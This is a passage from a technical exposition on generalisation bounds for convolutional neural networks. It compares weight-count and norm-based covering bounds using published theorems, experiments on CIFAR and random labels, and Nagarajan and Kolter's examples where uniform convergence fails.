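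They also reduce the weight count itself. If the matrix whose columns are a layer's filters has low rank a, every filter is a combination of the same a basic patterns, and far fewer numbers determine the layer. Zhou and Feng count a × (rows + columns + 1) of them. In the ten-layer example, one layer's matrix has 2,304 rows and 256 columns, so it contains 589,824 weights. At rank 10 the count falls to 25,610. Their formula overcounts slightly, and for this matrix it exceeds the plain weight count at ranks above 230.

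Let θ be the total of these counts, including one for the dense layer. Layer i has cᵢ filters of length at most bᵢ, with kᵢ by kᵢ windows placed tᵢ pixels apart, and the dense layer's weights have length at most b. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the class has a gap of at most

√( (θϱ + log(4/δ)) / 2n ), where

ϱ = Σ log( √cᵢ bᵢ (kᵢ − tᵢ + 1) / 4p ) + log b + log(n / 128p²).

The 4 in the denominator comes from the sigmoid, whose slope is at most 1/4. Very small filters can make ϱ negative, and the formula then has no meaning.

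The conversion is a union bound over one cover with radius proportional to 1/n. This explains the log n in ϱ, which the abstract leaves out, and the small constant of 1/2.

With ten layers, bᵢ = 1.5, b = 1 and no pooling, each layer adds log 18, or about 2.9, to ϱ. For a billion examples, ϱ is about 45. If we leave out the dense layer's count, the bound is 0.36 with the full weight count for the other layers and 0.076 at rank 10. Both θ and ϱ are sums over layers, so the bound grows in proportion to depth, as Long and Sedghi's does when every layer moves by the same amount.

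The theorem requires a minimum sample size, which includes an unspecified constant and a factor of 1/δ². For the example at full rank and 99% confidence, the minimum is about 1.8 million times that constant. The factor 1/δ² comes from Markov's inequality, which Zhou and Feng use to control the error of replacing a network with its representative. But the loss is Lipschitz in the weights for every input, so this error never exceeds a fixed bound. A proof that used this bound should not need the factor.

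Zhou and Feng use the same method to bound the difference between the gradient of the training loss and that of the expected loss. Hoeffding's inequality requires a limit on the size of the quantity being averaged. For the loss this limit is 1, but a gradient can be as large as the product of the layers' factors, so the product of norms again multiplies the whole bound. In the ten-layer example this product is 18¹⁰, or about 3.6 trillion.

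The assumption of exactly low rank is restrictive, because randomly initialised filters almost always have full rank and ordinary training rarely makes any singular value exactly zero. The theorem suits networks whose designers have factorised or compressed the filters. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) relaxes the assumption by replacing the rank with a sum of p-th powers of the singular values, for p between 0 and 2. For small p above zero, this sum is close to the rank but gives less weight to very small singular values. The drawback is that for p above zero, a power of the product of norms reappears outside the logarithm.

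### The best rate from counting weights

The table below compares the three theorems. The row on depth assumes layers of fixed width that can each stretch a signal by the same factor, greater than 1.

| | Long and Sedghi | Lin and Zhang | Zhou and Feng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on the weights | total distance β from the initial weights | length and operator norm, layer by layer | length and rank of the filters, layer by layer |
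| Conversion | Giné and Guillou's inequality | Dudley's integral | union bound over one cover |
| Main term | √(W(β + log λ) / n) | K^(1/4) √(W/n) | √(θϱ / n) |
| Growth with depth | proportional to L | exponential | proportional to L |
| Image size, convolutional layers only | no effect | m^(1/8) | only in the condition on n |

Ledent and colleagues conclude that the tightest bounds of this kind, for both convolutional and dense networks, scale like √(WL/n) up to logarithmic factors. The factor L comes from the logarithm of the product of norms. They list Long and Sedghi's bound with an additional factor for the layers' norms, presumably because β grows in proportion to those norms. Raising a layer's norm from 1 to 10 adds at least 9 to β but only log 10, about 2.3, to the logarithm of the product.

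Ledent and colleagues also note that √(WL/n) agrees with the classical lower bounds on the VC dimension of networks with unrestricted weights. For networks that stay near their initial weights, Long and Sedghi's bound replaces the L in the general rate with β, the total distance from those weights. For a hundred-layer network with a total distance of 5, the bound therefore contains a factor of about √5 instead of √100.

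## Counting weights compared with measuring norms

In the theorems based on weight counts, √W multiplies the whole bound, and the best of them keep the sizes of the weights inside a logarithm. In norm-based bounds, the norms multiply the bound and W is inside the logarithm. Graf and colleagues derive one bound of each kind from a single cover of a convolutional layer, which makes the two easy to compare. For ordinary trained networks, the count-based bound is much smaller, but the norm-based bound varies far more with how the network was trained.

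### Maurey's lemma

Norm-based covers rely on Maurey's sparsification lemma. Suppose a vector U is a weighted average of vectors V₁, …, V_N, none of them longer than r. Then for every m, some unweighted average of m of these vectors, with repetitions allowed, lies within r/√m of U.

To prove this, we draw m of the vectors independently at random, choosing each Vᵢ with probability equal to its weight. The expected value of their average is U. Because the draws are independent, the expected squared distance between the average and U is at most r²/m, so at least one selection has a squared distance of at most r²/m. This bound does not depend on N or the dimension. With r = 1, some average of 100 vectors is within 0.1 of U, even in a million dimensions.

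The lemma applies to a convolutional layer because the layer is a weighted sum of elementary operations, one for each weight. Each operation copies one input channel, shifts it and adds it to one output channel. Allowing both signs gives 2W operations for a layer with W weights.

Graf and colleagues measure the weights with a group norm. For each output channel and each position in the window, they take the length of the list of weights across the input channels, and then add up these lengths. If the group norm is at most b, the layer is a weighted average of the 2W signed operations, after a rescaling that keeps their outputs on the sample no longer than b‖X‖. (Any leftover weight can go to pairs of opposite operations, which cancel.) Here ‖X‖ is the Frobenius norm of the layer's inputs, and the distance between two layers is the same as in Lin and Zhang's cover. By Maurey's lemma, an average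 of

m = ⌈b²‖X‖²/ε²⌉

operations approximates the layer to within ε. All such averages together form an ε-cover.

### Two bounds on one binomial coefficient

An average of m operations is a way of distributing m identical tokens among 2W boxes. The number of ways is the binomial coefficient "m + 2W − 1 choose 2W − 1", which has two simple upper bounds:

- Each of the m tokens has 2W boxes to go to, so there are at most (2W)^m ways.
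- Each of the first 2W − 1 boxes holds between 0 and m tokens, and the last box gets the rest, so there are at most (1 + m)^(2W−1) ways.

The entropy of the layer therefore satisfies both

log N ≤ m log(2W) and log N ≤ 2W log(1 + m).

The first bound is norm-based and, apart from rounding, proportional to b²‖X‖²/ε², with the weight count inside the logarithm. The second bound is proportional to the weight count, with the norms inside the logarithm.

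A 2 by 2 filter on a single channel has four weights and eight signed operations. There are 120 averages of m = 3 operations, and the norm-based bound on this number is 512, while the weight-counting bound is 16,384. For m = 20 there are 888,030 averages, and the bounds are about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ and 1.8 billion respectively. The two bounds are equal at m = 2W − 1, which is 7 here. The norm-based bound is smaller below this point, where the average has fewer terms than there are signed operations. Since m grows like 1/ε², the norm-based bound is again smaller at coarse scales and the weight-counting bound is smaller at fine scales.

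A weight count can give a better bound than the second one. For the same layer, the volume argument gives W log(3b‖X‖/ε), which is about a quarter as large when ε is very small. Maurey's lemma gives a larger bound at fine scales because it needs 1/ε² tokens for an accuracy of ε, and because many distributions of tokens produce the same layer after opposite operations cancel. Using the lemma instead of the volume argument can double the final bound on the gap.

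### Bounds for the whole network

To cover a network of L layers, Graf and colleagues combine the covers of single layers with the composition rule described earlier. Let sᵢ be the limit on the operator norm of layer i and bᵢ the limit on the group norm of its change from the initial weights. Let χ be the root-mean-square length of the training inputs and λ the Lipschitz constant of the ramp loss. For networks without shortcuts, the norms enter through

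Cᵢ = 4λχ (s₁ × … × s_L) bᵢ / sᵢ.

Write Wᵢ for the weight count of layer i, W_max for the largest of these counts, and H for the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1), which is about log n + 0.58. Dudley's integral then gives two bounds on the Rademacher complexity of the ramp losses. The norm-driven bound is

R ≤ 4/n + (12H/√n) √log(2W_max) ( Σ ⌈Cᵢ^(2/3)⌉ )^(3/2),

and the count-driven bound is

R ≤ (12/√n) √( Σ 2Wᵢ ( log(1 + ⌈L²Cᵢ²⌉) + 2.7 ) ).

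The bound on the gap is twice either value plus the usual confidence term. The constants are explicit, and both bounds hold for every sample size.

The power 2/3 comes from dividing the permitted error among the layers. If layer i receives a share αᵢ, its norm-based entropy is proportional to Cᵢ²/αᵢ². The total entropy is smallest when the shares are proportional to Cᵢ^(2/3), and it is then proportional to (Σ Cᵢ^(2/3))³. The count-driven bound uses equal shares, which puts L² inside its logarithm. The factor H appears only in the norm-driven bound because an entropy of order 1/ε² requires a cut-off in Dudley's integral.

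Suppose that every layer has the same C and the same number of weights. Leaving aside H and the rounding, the choice between the bounds depends on whether

L²C² log(2W_max) or 2W_max log(1 + L²C²)

is smaller. They cross where L²C² is about 2W_max, and the norm-driven bound is smaller below the crossing. For the ten-layer network with 256 channels, 2W_max is about 1.18 million, so the crossing is at C ≈ 109. With operator norms of 1, λ = 10 and χ = 1, C is 40b, which puts the crossing at b ≈ 2.7.

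For 50,000 examples, the factor H lowers the crossing to b ≈ 0.2, where both bounds are above 600. A layer has 2,304 lists of weights, one for each output channel and window position, so at this b the average list may change by a length of only about 0.0001. Raising every operator norm to 1.5 multiplies C by 1.5⁹, or about 38, but adds only about 7 to the logarithm in the count-driven bound. Graf and colleagues conclude that the norm-driven bound favours shallow networks and the count-driven bound favours narrow ones.

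The rounding also matters when the weights are near their initial values. Every layer that has moved contributes at least 1 to the sum, so in this example the norm-driven bound cannot fall below about 72. Replacing every rounded-up number ⌈t⌉ with 2t removes this floor. The replacement works because a single function already covers the layer when m would be below 1. The change introduces a factor of √2 but lets the bound shrink to almost nothing as b goes to zero.

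### Norm-based bounds for convolutions

The strategy comes from Bartlett and colleagues, who in 2017 applied Maurey's lemma to the full matrix of each layer. For dense layers, their bound is the norm-driven bound above with 9 log n in place of 12H and without the rounding. Graf and colleagues attribute most of the difference to what they consider a minor mistake in the earlier proof, which drops the rounding from the bound for one layer.

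For convolutional layers the difference is large, because the full matrix contains every filter once per position. With 32 by 32 maps and 3 by 3 windows, the group norm of the matrix is at least 1,024/3, or about 341, times that of the filters, and the bound grows by at least the same factor. Since the entropy depends on the square of the norm, accounting for convolution lowers the norm-based entropy by a factor of at least 116,500. Small windows and weight sharing reduced the weight count by the same factor in the ten-layer example.

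Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues (2019), in *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks*, count each filter once in a different way. They start from a theorem about linear functions whose weights have length at most a, on data points of length at most r. Its entropy bound is of order a²r²/ε² times the logarithm of the number of data points, even when ε limits the largest error on the sample instead of the average. Because the bound grows only logarithmically with the number of data points, they treat every combination of a training example, a window and an output channel as a separate data point. The filter's norm then enters the bound once, however many windows the filter is applied to.

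In a simplified version of the theorem, each layer except the last contributes a product of four factors:

- the loss's Lipschitz constant λ,
- the operator norms of all the other layers,
- the total length of the changes in the layer's filters,
- the square root of the number of positions left after pooling.

The full-matrix approach has a factor equal to the number of positions before pooling, where this bound has the square root of the number after pooling. If pooling reduces 1,024 positions to 256, the factor is 16 in this bound and 1,024 in the full-matrix approach.

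The output layer also contributes less to this theorem's bound. If each of the K classes has a weight vector of length a, the group norm of these vectors is Ka, but the bound uses the length of all the weights taken as one vector, which is a√K. For 100 classes, this makes the output layer's contribution ten times smaller.

A further refinement replaces products of operator norms with quantities measured on the training examples. These are usually much smaller, because operator norms describe the worst possible input. To justify the replacement, the proof modifies the loss so that it also becomes large when the norm of a hidden layer's output is much larger than its measured limit. This rarely happens on the training examples, so the theorem guarantees that it rarely happens on new ones.

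Graf and colleagues compared their norm-driven bound with the 2019 bound by Ledent and colleagues on two-layer networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. Their bound was about 470,000 with 32 filters and 13 million with 8,192, while the 2019 bound was 5 million and 450 million. The numerical constants, 48 and 768, account for a factor of 16 in the difference. The norms alone were smaller in the 2019 bound for two networks, by a factor of about three in the narrowest and 16 in one with extensive pooling.

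Ledent and colleagues argue that norm-based bounds have an advantage because their complexity term vanishes as the weights approach their initial values, whereas the weight-count bound they compare against stays proportional to √W. This is a fair objection to the square-root form of Long and Sedghi's theorem, but the linear form also vanishes, in proportion to β.

### A worked comparison

Long and Sedghi compare their bound with that of Bartlett and colleagues for a network of L layers, with c channels throughout, k by k windows and d by d feature maps. Every layer starts as the identity map, and training adds 1/k² to every weight. The calculation ignores edge effects.

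An image with the same brightness everywhere in every channel shows how far the operator norm rises. Each output is the original value plus k²c contributions of 1/k² times that value, so each layer's norm goes from 1 to 1 + c, and the distance from initialisation is β = cL. The change in a layer's full matrix has cd² rows of length √c/k, and its group norm is therefore c^(3/2)d²/k. Apart from constants, the confidence term and the common factor 1/√n, the two bounds are

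- norm-based: λ (c + 1)^L √c (d²/k) L^(3/2) log(dcL),
- count-based: c^(3/2)kL + ck√(L log λ).

The paper prints the last term without the L. It belongs there because W = Lk²c², so √(W log λ) is ck√(L log λ).

With ten layers, 256 channels, 3 by 3 windows, 32 by 32 maps and λ = 10, the count-based expression is about 127,000. The norm-based one is about 2 × 10³⁰ even without its logarithm, mostly because of the factor 257¹⁰.

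This example is hard on the norm-based bound, because it raises every operator norm from 1 to 257 and uses the full matrix. For a gentler test, let training raise each layer's norm to 1 + a by adding a/(k²c) to every weight, and use the group norm of the filters, which is a√c. The norm-based expression, again without its logarithms, becomes

λ L^(3/2) √c a(1 + a)^(L−1),

or about 5,060 a(1 + a)⁹. The count-based one is √(W(La + log λ)). At a = 0.1 they are about 1,200 and 4,400, and at a = 1 they are 2.6 million and 8,500. They cross near a = 0.2. The constants and the factor H in the explicit bounds push the crossing much lower, but there is always a region around the initial weights where measuring norms is better.

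### Measurements on trained networks

Graf and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one with 6 layers and one with 11, and both were far outside that region. They used the final weight norms to evaluate a range of published bounds, and every bound was vacuous. The two bounds that depend mainly on weight counts, one from Lin and Zhang and one from Graf and colleagues, were the smallest. Graf and colleagues' norm-driven bound was smaller than that of Bartlett and colleagues, as it should be for convolutions. Older bounds that multiply together Frobenius norms or sums of absolute weights grew faster with depth.

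Both networks fitted the training data, and their test errors were 27.5% for the 6-layer network and 22.1% for the 11-layer network. The deeper network therefore had the smaller gap between training and test error, although it has more weights (5.3 million compared with 2.4 million).

The main experiment tested how tightly the norms of the 18-layer residual network without batch normalisation could be restricted before its test error rose. After every 15 training steps, an extra step moved each layer's weights back towards the region allowed by limits on the operator norm and on the distance from the initial weights. The table compares unrestricted training with the tightest limits that did not increase the test error. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes and is the hardest of the three data sets.

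| Data set | Training | Training error | Test error | Gap | Norm-driven bound | Count-driven bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | unrestricted | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 880 |
| CIFAR-100 | unrestricted | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 930 |
| Tiny ImageNet | unrestricted | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 4.5 × 10¹³ | 1,100 |
| CIFAR-10 | restricted | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 780 |
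| CIFAR-100 | restricted | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 2.6 × 10⁸ | 790 |
| Tiny ImageNet | restricted | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 8.9 × 10⁸ | 890 |

The last two columns are bounds on the Rademacher complexity, so the bounds on the gap are more than twice as large. For the restricted network on CIFAR-10, the count-driven bound would fall below 0.5 with about 2.4 million times as many examples, and the norm-driven bound with more than 10¹⁷ times as many.

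The restrictions limited every layer's operator norm to 0.8, whereas the median without restrictions was between 1.6 and 3.1. The norm-based bound was still very large. One reason is that, with shortcut connections, a block with two layers of norm 0.8 can stretch distances by a factor of 1.64, and the whole network can stretch them by a factor of roughly 90.

### How well each bound follows the gap

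In Graf and colleagues' experiments, the count-driven bound is tighter, but the norm-driven bound responds more to the restrictions. Under them, the norm-driven bound fell by a factor of about 56 on CIFAR-10, 650 on CIFAR-100 and 50,000 on Tiny ImageNet, while the count-driven bound fell by only 11% to 19%. Graf and colleagues conclude that the norm-driven bound is the better guide to the generalisation gap, and that the count-driven bound apparently fails to capture the effect of the restrictions.

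The table supports a weaker conclusion. The norm-driven bound ranks the six networks in exactly the same order as the gap, but the count-driven bound nearly does too, with only 880 and 890 the wrong way round. All six have the same architecture, so the weight count cannot explain any differences among them. The count-driven bound varies only because the same norms appear in its logarithm. The gap varies by a factor of four, the count-driven bound by a factor of 1.4 and the norm-driven bound by a factor of 250,000, so neither bound is close to proportional to the gap.

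The gap fell mainly because the restricted networks no longer fitted their training data, and the test error improved by at most three percentage points. Each row is also a single training run.

An additional experiment with an 11-layer network without shortcuts is evidence against the norm as a predictor of the gap. On CIFAR-10, restrictions lowered the norm-driven bound from 1.2 × 10¹² to 6.6 × 10⁸, but the gap stayed at 0.17. On CIFAR-100, the same restrictions gave the same bound, but the gap was 0.43. The bound is practically the same for two networks with the same limits and margin parameter and inputs of similar length, however hard the labels are to predict. This is true of any bound that holds uniformly over such a class.

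Restricting the norms also did not make weights easier to remove. Graf and colleagues set the smallest weights of the residual networks trained on CIFAR-100 to zero. To keep a median test accuracy of 46%, they could remove about 30% of the weights from unrestricted networks but only 20% from restricted ones. Restricting the norms and reducing the number of weights are therefore different kinds of simplification.

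### Between the count and the norm

In 2019, Ledent and colleagues argued that no bound could combine the advantages of the two approaches, because the proof must put each quantity either inside or outside the logarithm. In their 2025 paper on low-rank filters, Ledent and colleagues compromise between the two approaches by treating a layer's large and small singular values differently.

Arrange a layer's filters as a matrix with U rows, one for each output channel, and D columns, one for each number in a window, counting all input channels. Let S be the sum of the p-th powers of its singular values, for some p between 0 and 2, and suppose that the inputs have length at most 1. The cover of one layer then takes three steps:

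1. Choose a threshold τ. At most S/τ^p singular values can exceed it.
2. The part of the matrix with the large singular values has low rank, so about (U + D)S/τ^p numbers describe it. Counting these numbers gives an entropy of the same order, times a logarithm.
3. In the remaining part, no singular value exceeds τ, so its squared length is at most τ² min(U, D). A norm-based cover gives an entropy of order τ² min(U, D)/ε², again times a logarithm.

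Raising τ makes the first part cheaper and the second more expensive. At the best threshold, the total is of order

(U + D) (S/ε^p)^(2/(p+2)),

times a logarithm. At p = 0, S is the rank, and the layer's weight count UD gives way to rank × (channels + patch size), that is, rank × (U + D). For the 256-channel layer at rank 10, this is 25,600, almost the same as Zhou and Feng's count. At p = 2 the entropy grows like 1/ε, more slowly than the usual 1/ε² of norm-based covers, but the factor U + D remains. The authors acknowledge this slight bias towards counting.

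In the theorem for whole convolutional networks, the product of operator norms is raised to the power p/(p + 2), which runs from 0 to 1/2. Each layer can have its own p, and one can choose these values after training because the bound holds for all of them at once. Each layer's contribution also contains its number of outputs (channels times positions) raised to a power that increases with p.

These extra factors limit how much the interpolation can gain. Take one of the 256-channel layers on 32 by 32 maps and suppose that it has ten singular values of 1 and 246 much smaller ones. With ten layers, λ = 10 and a product of norms of 1, and without the logarithms, the theorem gives these results:

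- If the small singular values are 0.01, no positive p improves on p = 0, where the full rank of 256 makes the count larger than the layer's number of weights.
- If they are one millionth, the best p is about 0.2, and the layer counts as roughly 400,000 weights instead of 589,824.

So singular values have to be extremely small before the theorem can take advantage of them, unless they are exactly zero.

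Weight decay, which penalises squared weights during training, gives some reason to expect low rank in deep networks. Ledent and colleagues cite an exact result for a chain of L linear layers with no nonlinearities between them. The smallest total of squared weights that produces a given matrix is L times the sum of the matrix's singular values, each raised to the power 2/L. Weight decay therefore acts on the product of the layers like a penalty on this sum. A singular value of 0.01 adds 1% as much to the sum as a singular value of 1 when there are two layers, but 40% as much when there are ten, so with more layers the penalty more strongly favours a few large singular values over many small ones.

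Most of the evidence for nonlinear networks concerns the rank of the signals between layers, which is related to but different from the rank of the weights. Using low rank also means measuring the weights' distance from zero, whereas measuring it from the initial weights usually gives better norm-based bounds.

Ledent and colleagues evaluated their bounds on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Replacing the product of operator norms with measured signal lengths often reduced the bounds substantially, but the smaller networks and layers did not always have low rank. They report that the bounds remain vacuous for large networks unless aggressively optimised, for example by truncating the ranks by hand or controlling the norms during training.

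## Why the count is loose for overparameterised networks

Weight-count bounds are loose partly because of their constants and logarithms, which better proofs could reduce. But for an overparameterised network, the ratio of weights to training examples alone puts the bound above 1. It is hard to remove this ratio from the bound without using information about the data, the training procedure or the trained weights.

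### The factors in a bound of 880

Graf and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 without restrictions. The count-driven bound on its Rademacher complexity was 880, while the actual gap was 0.24. The bound is the product of 12, √(2W/n) and the square root of a logarithmic term that contains the norms.

We can estimate the logarithmic term from the same network's norm-driven bound of 1.0 × 10¹⁰. If the 17 trainable layers contribute equally, each Cᵢ must be about 6 × 10⁷. The logarithmic term is then about 44, and its square root is 6.6. This leaves about 11 for √(2W/n), which corresponds to roughly 3 million weights.

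That is fewer than one would expect. The 3 by 3 filters of a standard 18-layer residual network contain 10,987,200 weights, and with that count the bound would be about 1,670. Either the network was narrower than the standard one, or the published value does not follow the printed formula exactly. The table shows both possibilities:

| Factor | W ≈ 3 million | W ≈ 11 million |
|---|---|---|
| Constant from chaining | 12 | 12 |
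| √(2W/n) | 11 | 21 |
| Square root of the logarithmic term | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Product | 880 | 1,670 |

The bound on the gap is twice the product, or about 1,760 for the smaller network. Much of this comes from the large constants in chaining. A union bound over a single cover gives about 25 for the same network, taking log(3B/ε) = 20, which is roughly its value for these norms. If the logarithm could also be reduced to 1, the bound would be √(W/2n), which is 5.5 for 3 million weights and 10.5 for 11 million. This is below 1 only if W is less than 2n, which is 100,000 for this data set.

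### Wider networks and larger samples

Long and Sedghi tested the dependence on W directly by widening a ten-layer network, and the generalisation gap stayed almost flat. They changed only the number of channels, trained each version with many learning rates and three batch sizes, and averaged the results over five random initialisations.

One suggested explanation, which is consistent with the bound, is that wider networks end up closer to their initial weights. The measured distance did tend to fall as W increased, although it fluctuated. But the bound's main term is √(W(β + log λ)/n), so when the distance β is much larger than log λ, β would have to shrink like 1/W to keep the bound flat.

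Doubling the number of channels quadruples W. To keep the bound from growing in a network with β = 5 and λ = 10, the sum β + log λ would have to drop from 7.3 to 1.8, which is impossible because log λ alone is 2.3. Under the sharper expression log B = β + log λ + log β, the bound can stay the same if β falls from 5 to about 0.54. A decrease in β proportional to 1/√W is enough only when B is already below 1, where the linear form applies.

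Long and Sedghi also found that the gap increased with the product Wβ. This is weak evidence that W matters, because the learning rate and batch size also affect β, and differences in β alone could produce the trend. Comparing networks of different widths at the same β would separate the two effects. If the gap followed the bound, doubling the number of channels in this comparison would double the gap.

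The distance from initialisation depends on the sample size as well. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained dense five-layer networks on MNIST, one example at a time, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. With more training examples,

- the test error fell like n^(−0.43),
- the Euclidean distance from the initial weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4,
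- the product of the layers' operator norms grew in proportion to n.

Norm-based bounds, including that of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, increased with the sample size n, roughly as n^0.68. They behaved better when training used larger batches.

Weight-count bounds do better by this criterion. If β also grew like n^0.4, then √(Wβ/n) would fall like n^(−0.3), more slowly than the test error. A bound with the product of norms inside a logarithm would fall almost as fast as n^(−0.5).

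### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained standard networks without changing the training settings. A small version of the convolutional network Inception, with 1,649,402 parameters, still reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was about 10%, the same as guessing. Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

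The argument from this experiment to vacuous bounds has three steps:

1. The class of networks contains one that fits almost any labelling of the training images.
2. The Rademacher complexity R(G) is therefore close to 1/2, its maximum for losses between 0 and 1.
3. A bound of the form L̂(f) + 2R(G) is then close to 1 or above it.

The experiment supports step 1 for typical labellings, which is enough because R(G) is an average over random signs. Step 2 requires a network with loss 1 on the examples whose sign is positive and loss 0 on the rest. Such a network misclassifies a prescribed set of about half the images. Zhang and colleagues tested this case too. They replaced each label, with probability p, by a random one from the ten classes, so about 0.9p of the labels were wrong. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every p tested.

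Step 2 also requires the ramp loss to be 0, which happens only if the margin is at least 1/λ, and accuracy alone does not guarantee this. If the class puts no limit on the last layer, multiplying that layer's weights by a large enough constant makes the margins sufficient. A class with a limit on β may contain networks that fit the random labels but none that fit them with a sufficient margin.

A more direct argument avoids Rademacher complexity. The bounds discussed here have the same right-hand side for every data distribution, including one with random labels. For the version of Inception without batch normalisation, the gap on random labels was 90 percentage points, so a valid bound for a class that contains this network must be at least about 0.9. The bound is the same for real labels, where the gap was only 18 points.

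Both arguments apply only to classes large enough to contain the networks fitted to random labels. Fitting real labels may require less movement from the initial weights, and a bound evaluated at the measured distance D would then be smaller for them. There is some evidence that restricting the class can exclude networks that fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues' version of AlexNet failed to converge on random labels with weight decay, although Inception and the dense networks still fitted them.

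In Long and Sedghi's bound, however, the distance D appears under a square root, so if real labels require a distance r times smaller, the bound falls by a factor of at most √r. Starting from 0.9, it drops below 0.5 only if r is more than 3.2, and it reaches the actual gap of 0.18 only if r is at least 25. The log λ term, which does not depend on the labels, raises both thresholds.

### Whether a better proof could help

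A bound that depends only on W and n and holds for every architecture cannot be informative for large networks. Zhang and colleagues construct a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + p weights that can represent any labelling of n distinct p-dimensional inputs. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this is 103,072 weights, or about two per image. At that size, some choice of weights fits any set of random labels, so the bound must also cover networks fitted to random labels.

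Deeper networks can store more than one label per weight. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves the VC-dimension lower bound of order WL log(W/L) mentioned earlier. The bound holds for some ReLU network with at most W weights and L layers, whenever L exceeds a constant and W exceeds a constant multiple of L. It matches the upper bound up to constants unless the depth is almost as large as the number of weights.

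The proof of the lower bound stores labels in the binary digits of the weights. Suppose we want to store an arbitrary table of zeros and ones with 1,000 rows and 20 columns.

1. Turn each row into a single number between 0 and 1 whose binary digits are the entries of that row. These 1,000 numbers are weights in the first layer.
2. Let each input specify one row and one column of the table. The first layer then outputs the number for that row.
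3. Later layers read off the digits of this number one at a time, and the network outputs the digit for the specified column.

The network needs 1,642 weights and 103 layers, according to Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues' formula. The table can contain any values, so the network shatters a set of 20,000 inputs, about 12 per weight. The logarithm in the general result comes from reading several digits at a time.

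Without limits on the weights, a bound on the zero-one loss that holds for all distributions cannot in general improve on the weight count. The same is true of any bound for convolutional networks that is stated in terms of W and L and covers all image sizes, because a convolutional layer on a single-pixel image is a dense layer, so the bound also covers dense networks. A particular convolutional architecture could still have a smaller VC dimension, because the lower bound is proved only for some network of each size, and the networks in the proof have sparse connections, unlike most image classifiers.

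The lower bound also does not settle the case where the norms are limited and the loss requires a margin. The network in the example needs slopes of more than a million to distinguish numbers that differ only in the twentieth binary digit, so it is far outside a class with a small β.

The covering argument gives an upper limit for these classes. Suppose that a class with W weights and constant B can produce every pattern of losses 0 and 1 on N examples. The 2^N loss functions are then at distance 1 from one another, so a cover with radius just below 1/2 needs a separate member for each. It follows that 2^N ≤ (6B)^W, or

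N ≤ W log₂(6B).

For β = 5 and λ = 10, this is about 15 examples per weight. The digit-reading construction does not show whether networks so close to their initial weights can come near this limit. If they cannot, a sharper theorem might replace W with a smaller quantity, but it would still have to be consistent with the experiments on random labels.

### A classifier that fails on an equally likely sample

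Nagarajan and Kolter construct examples in which the bound stays loose even when we shrink the class to only the functions that training returns.

In a version of their linear example with n = 1,000 training examples, the labels y are +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two parts. The short part equals 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The long part consists of D = 1,000,000 independent normal random numbers with variance 32/D and does not depend on the label. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes a gradient step with learning rate 1 on each example. Its weights are then 2nu on the short part and, on the long part, the sum of the training examples' long parts, each multiplied by its label.

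The classifier is right about an input when its score multiplied by the label is positive. This product behaves very differently on three kinds of input:

- On a new example, the short part contributes 4, and the long part contributes noise with a standard deviation of about 1. The classifier is wrong about once in 25,000 examples.
- On a training example, the long part contributes about 32, because the weights contain a copy of it. The product is about 36.
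- On a training example with the sign of the long part reversed, the contribution is −32 instead. The product is about −28, and the classifier is wrong.

Reversing the long part of every training example in S gives another sample S′, which is exactly as likely as S because the normal distribution is symmetric. The classifier trained on S has an expected error near zero but gets every example in S′ wrong.

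A two-sided uniform convergence bound limits the absolute difference between expected and average loss for every function in the class. It may fail on a fraction δ of samples, but they must be the same samples for every function. If δ is at most 1/4, the bound holds for both S and S′ with probability at least 1/2. The class contains the classifier trained on S, whose loss on S′ is 1, so the bound must be nearly 1.

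Nagarajan and Kolter prove that the actual generalisation gap is at most ε, but even the tightest two-sided uniform bound is at least 1 − ε. The result holds for every accuracy ε > 0 and δ ≤ 1/4, provided that D is at least a constant times both n log(n/δ) and n log(1/ε). It holds even if we keep only the classifiers that the algorithm returns on the samples for which the bound must hold.

The standard norm-based bound is also useless here. The weights have length 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the training margins are about 36, so the bound on the Rademacher complexity is about 0.94, even though that complexity can never exceed 1/2. Collecting more data does not lower the bound, because the length of the weights grows in proportion to √n.

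The result depends on the bound being two-sided, as Nagarajan and Kolter point out. The classifier's error on S′ is far higher than its expected error, so L − L̂ is close to −1. The one-sided gap L − L̂ cannot exceed ε for any classifier in the reduced class, because each has expected error at most ε. But this does not help prove that the classifiers generalise, since it assumes that their expected errors are already known to be small.

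The usual proofs use Hoeffding's inequality and symmetrisation, which work equally well in both directions. Covering-number bounds therefore also limit how far L̂ can exceed L, with small changes in the confidence term, so the theorem applies to them. Nagarajan and Kolter show that the PAC-Bayes bounds they consider, which are usually stated for one side only, also give nearly vacuous guarantees in their examples.

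Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a network trained in the ordinary way. The inputs had 1,000 dimensions, with one class on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.1. A two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units learned to separate them, and its test error fell like n^(−0.5) as the sample size n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. Moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label produced a sample with the same distribution as the original, but the network misclassified every point in it. They conjecture that large networks often learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny distortions near the training points, and that these distortions cause uniform convergence to fail.

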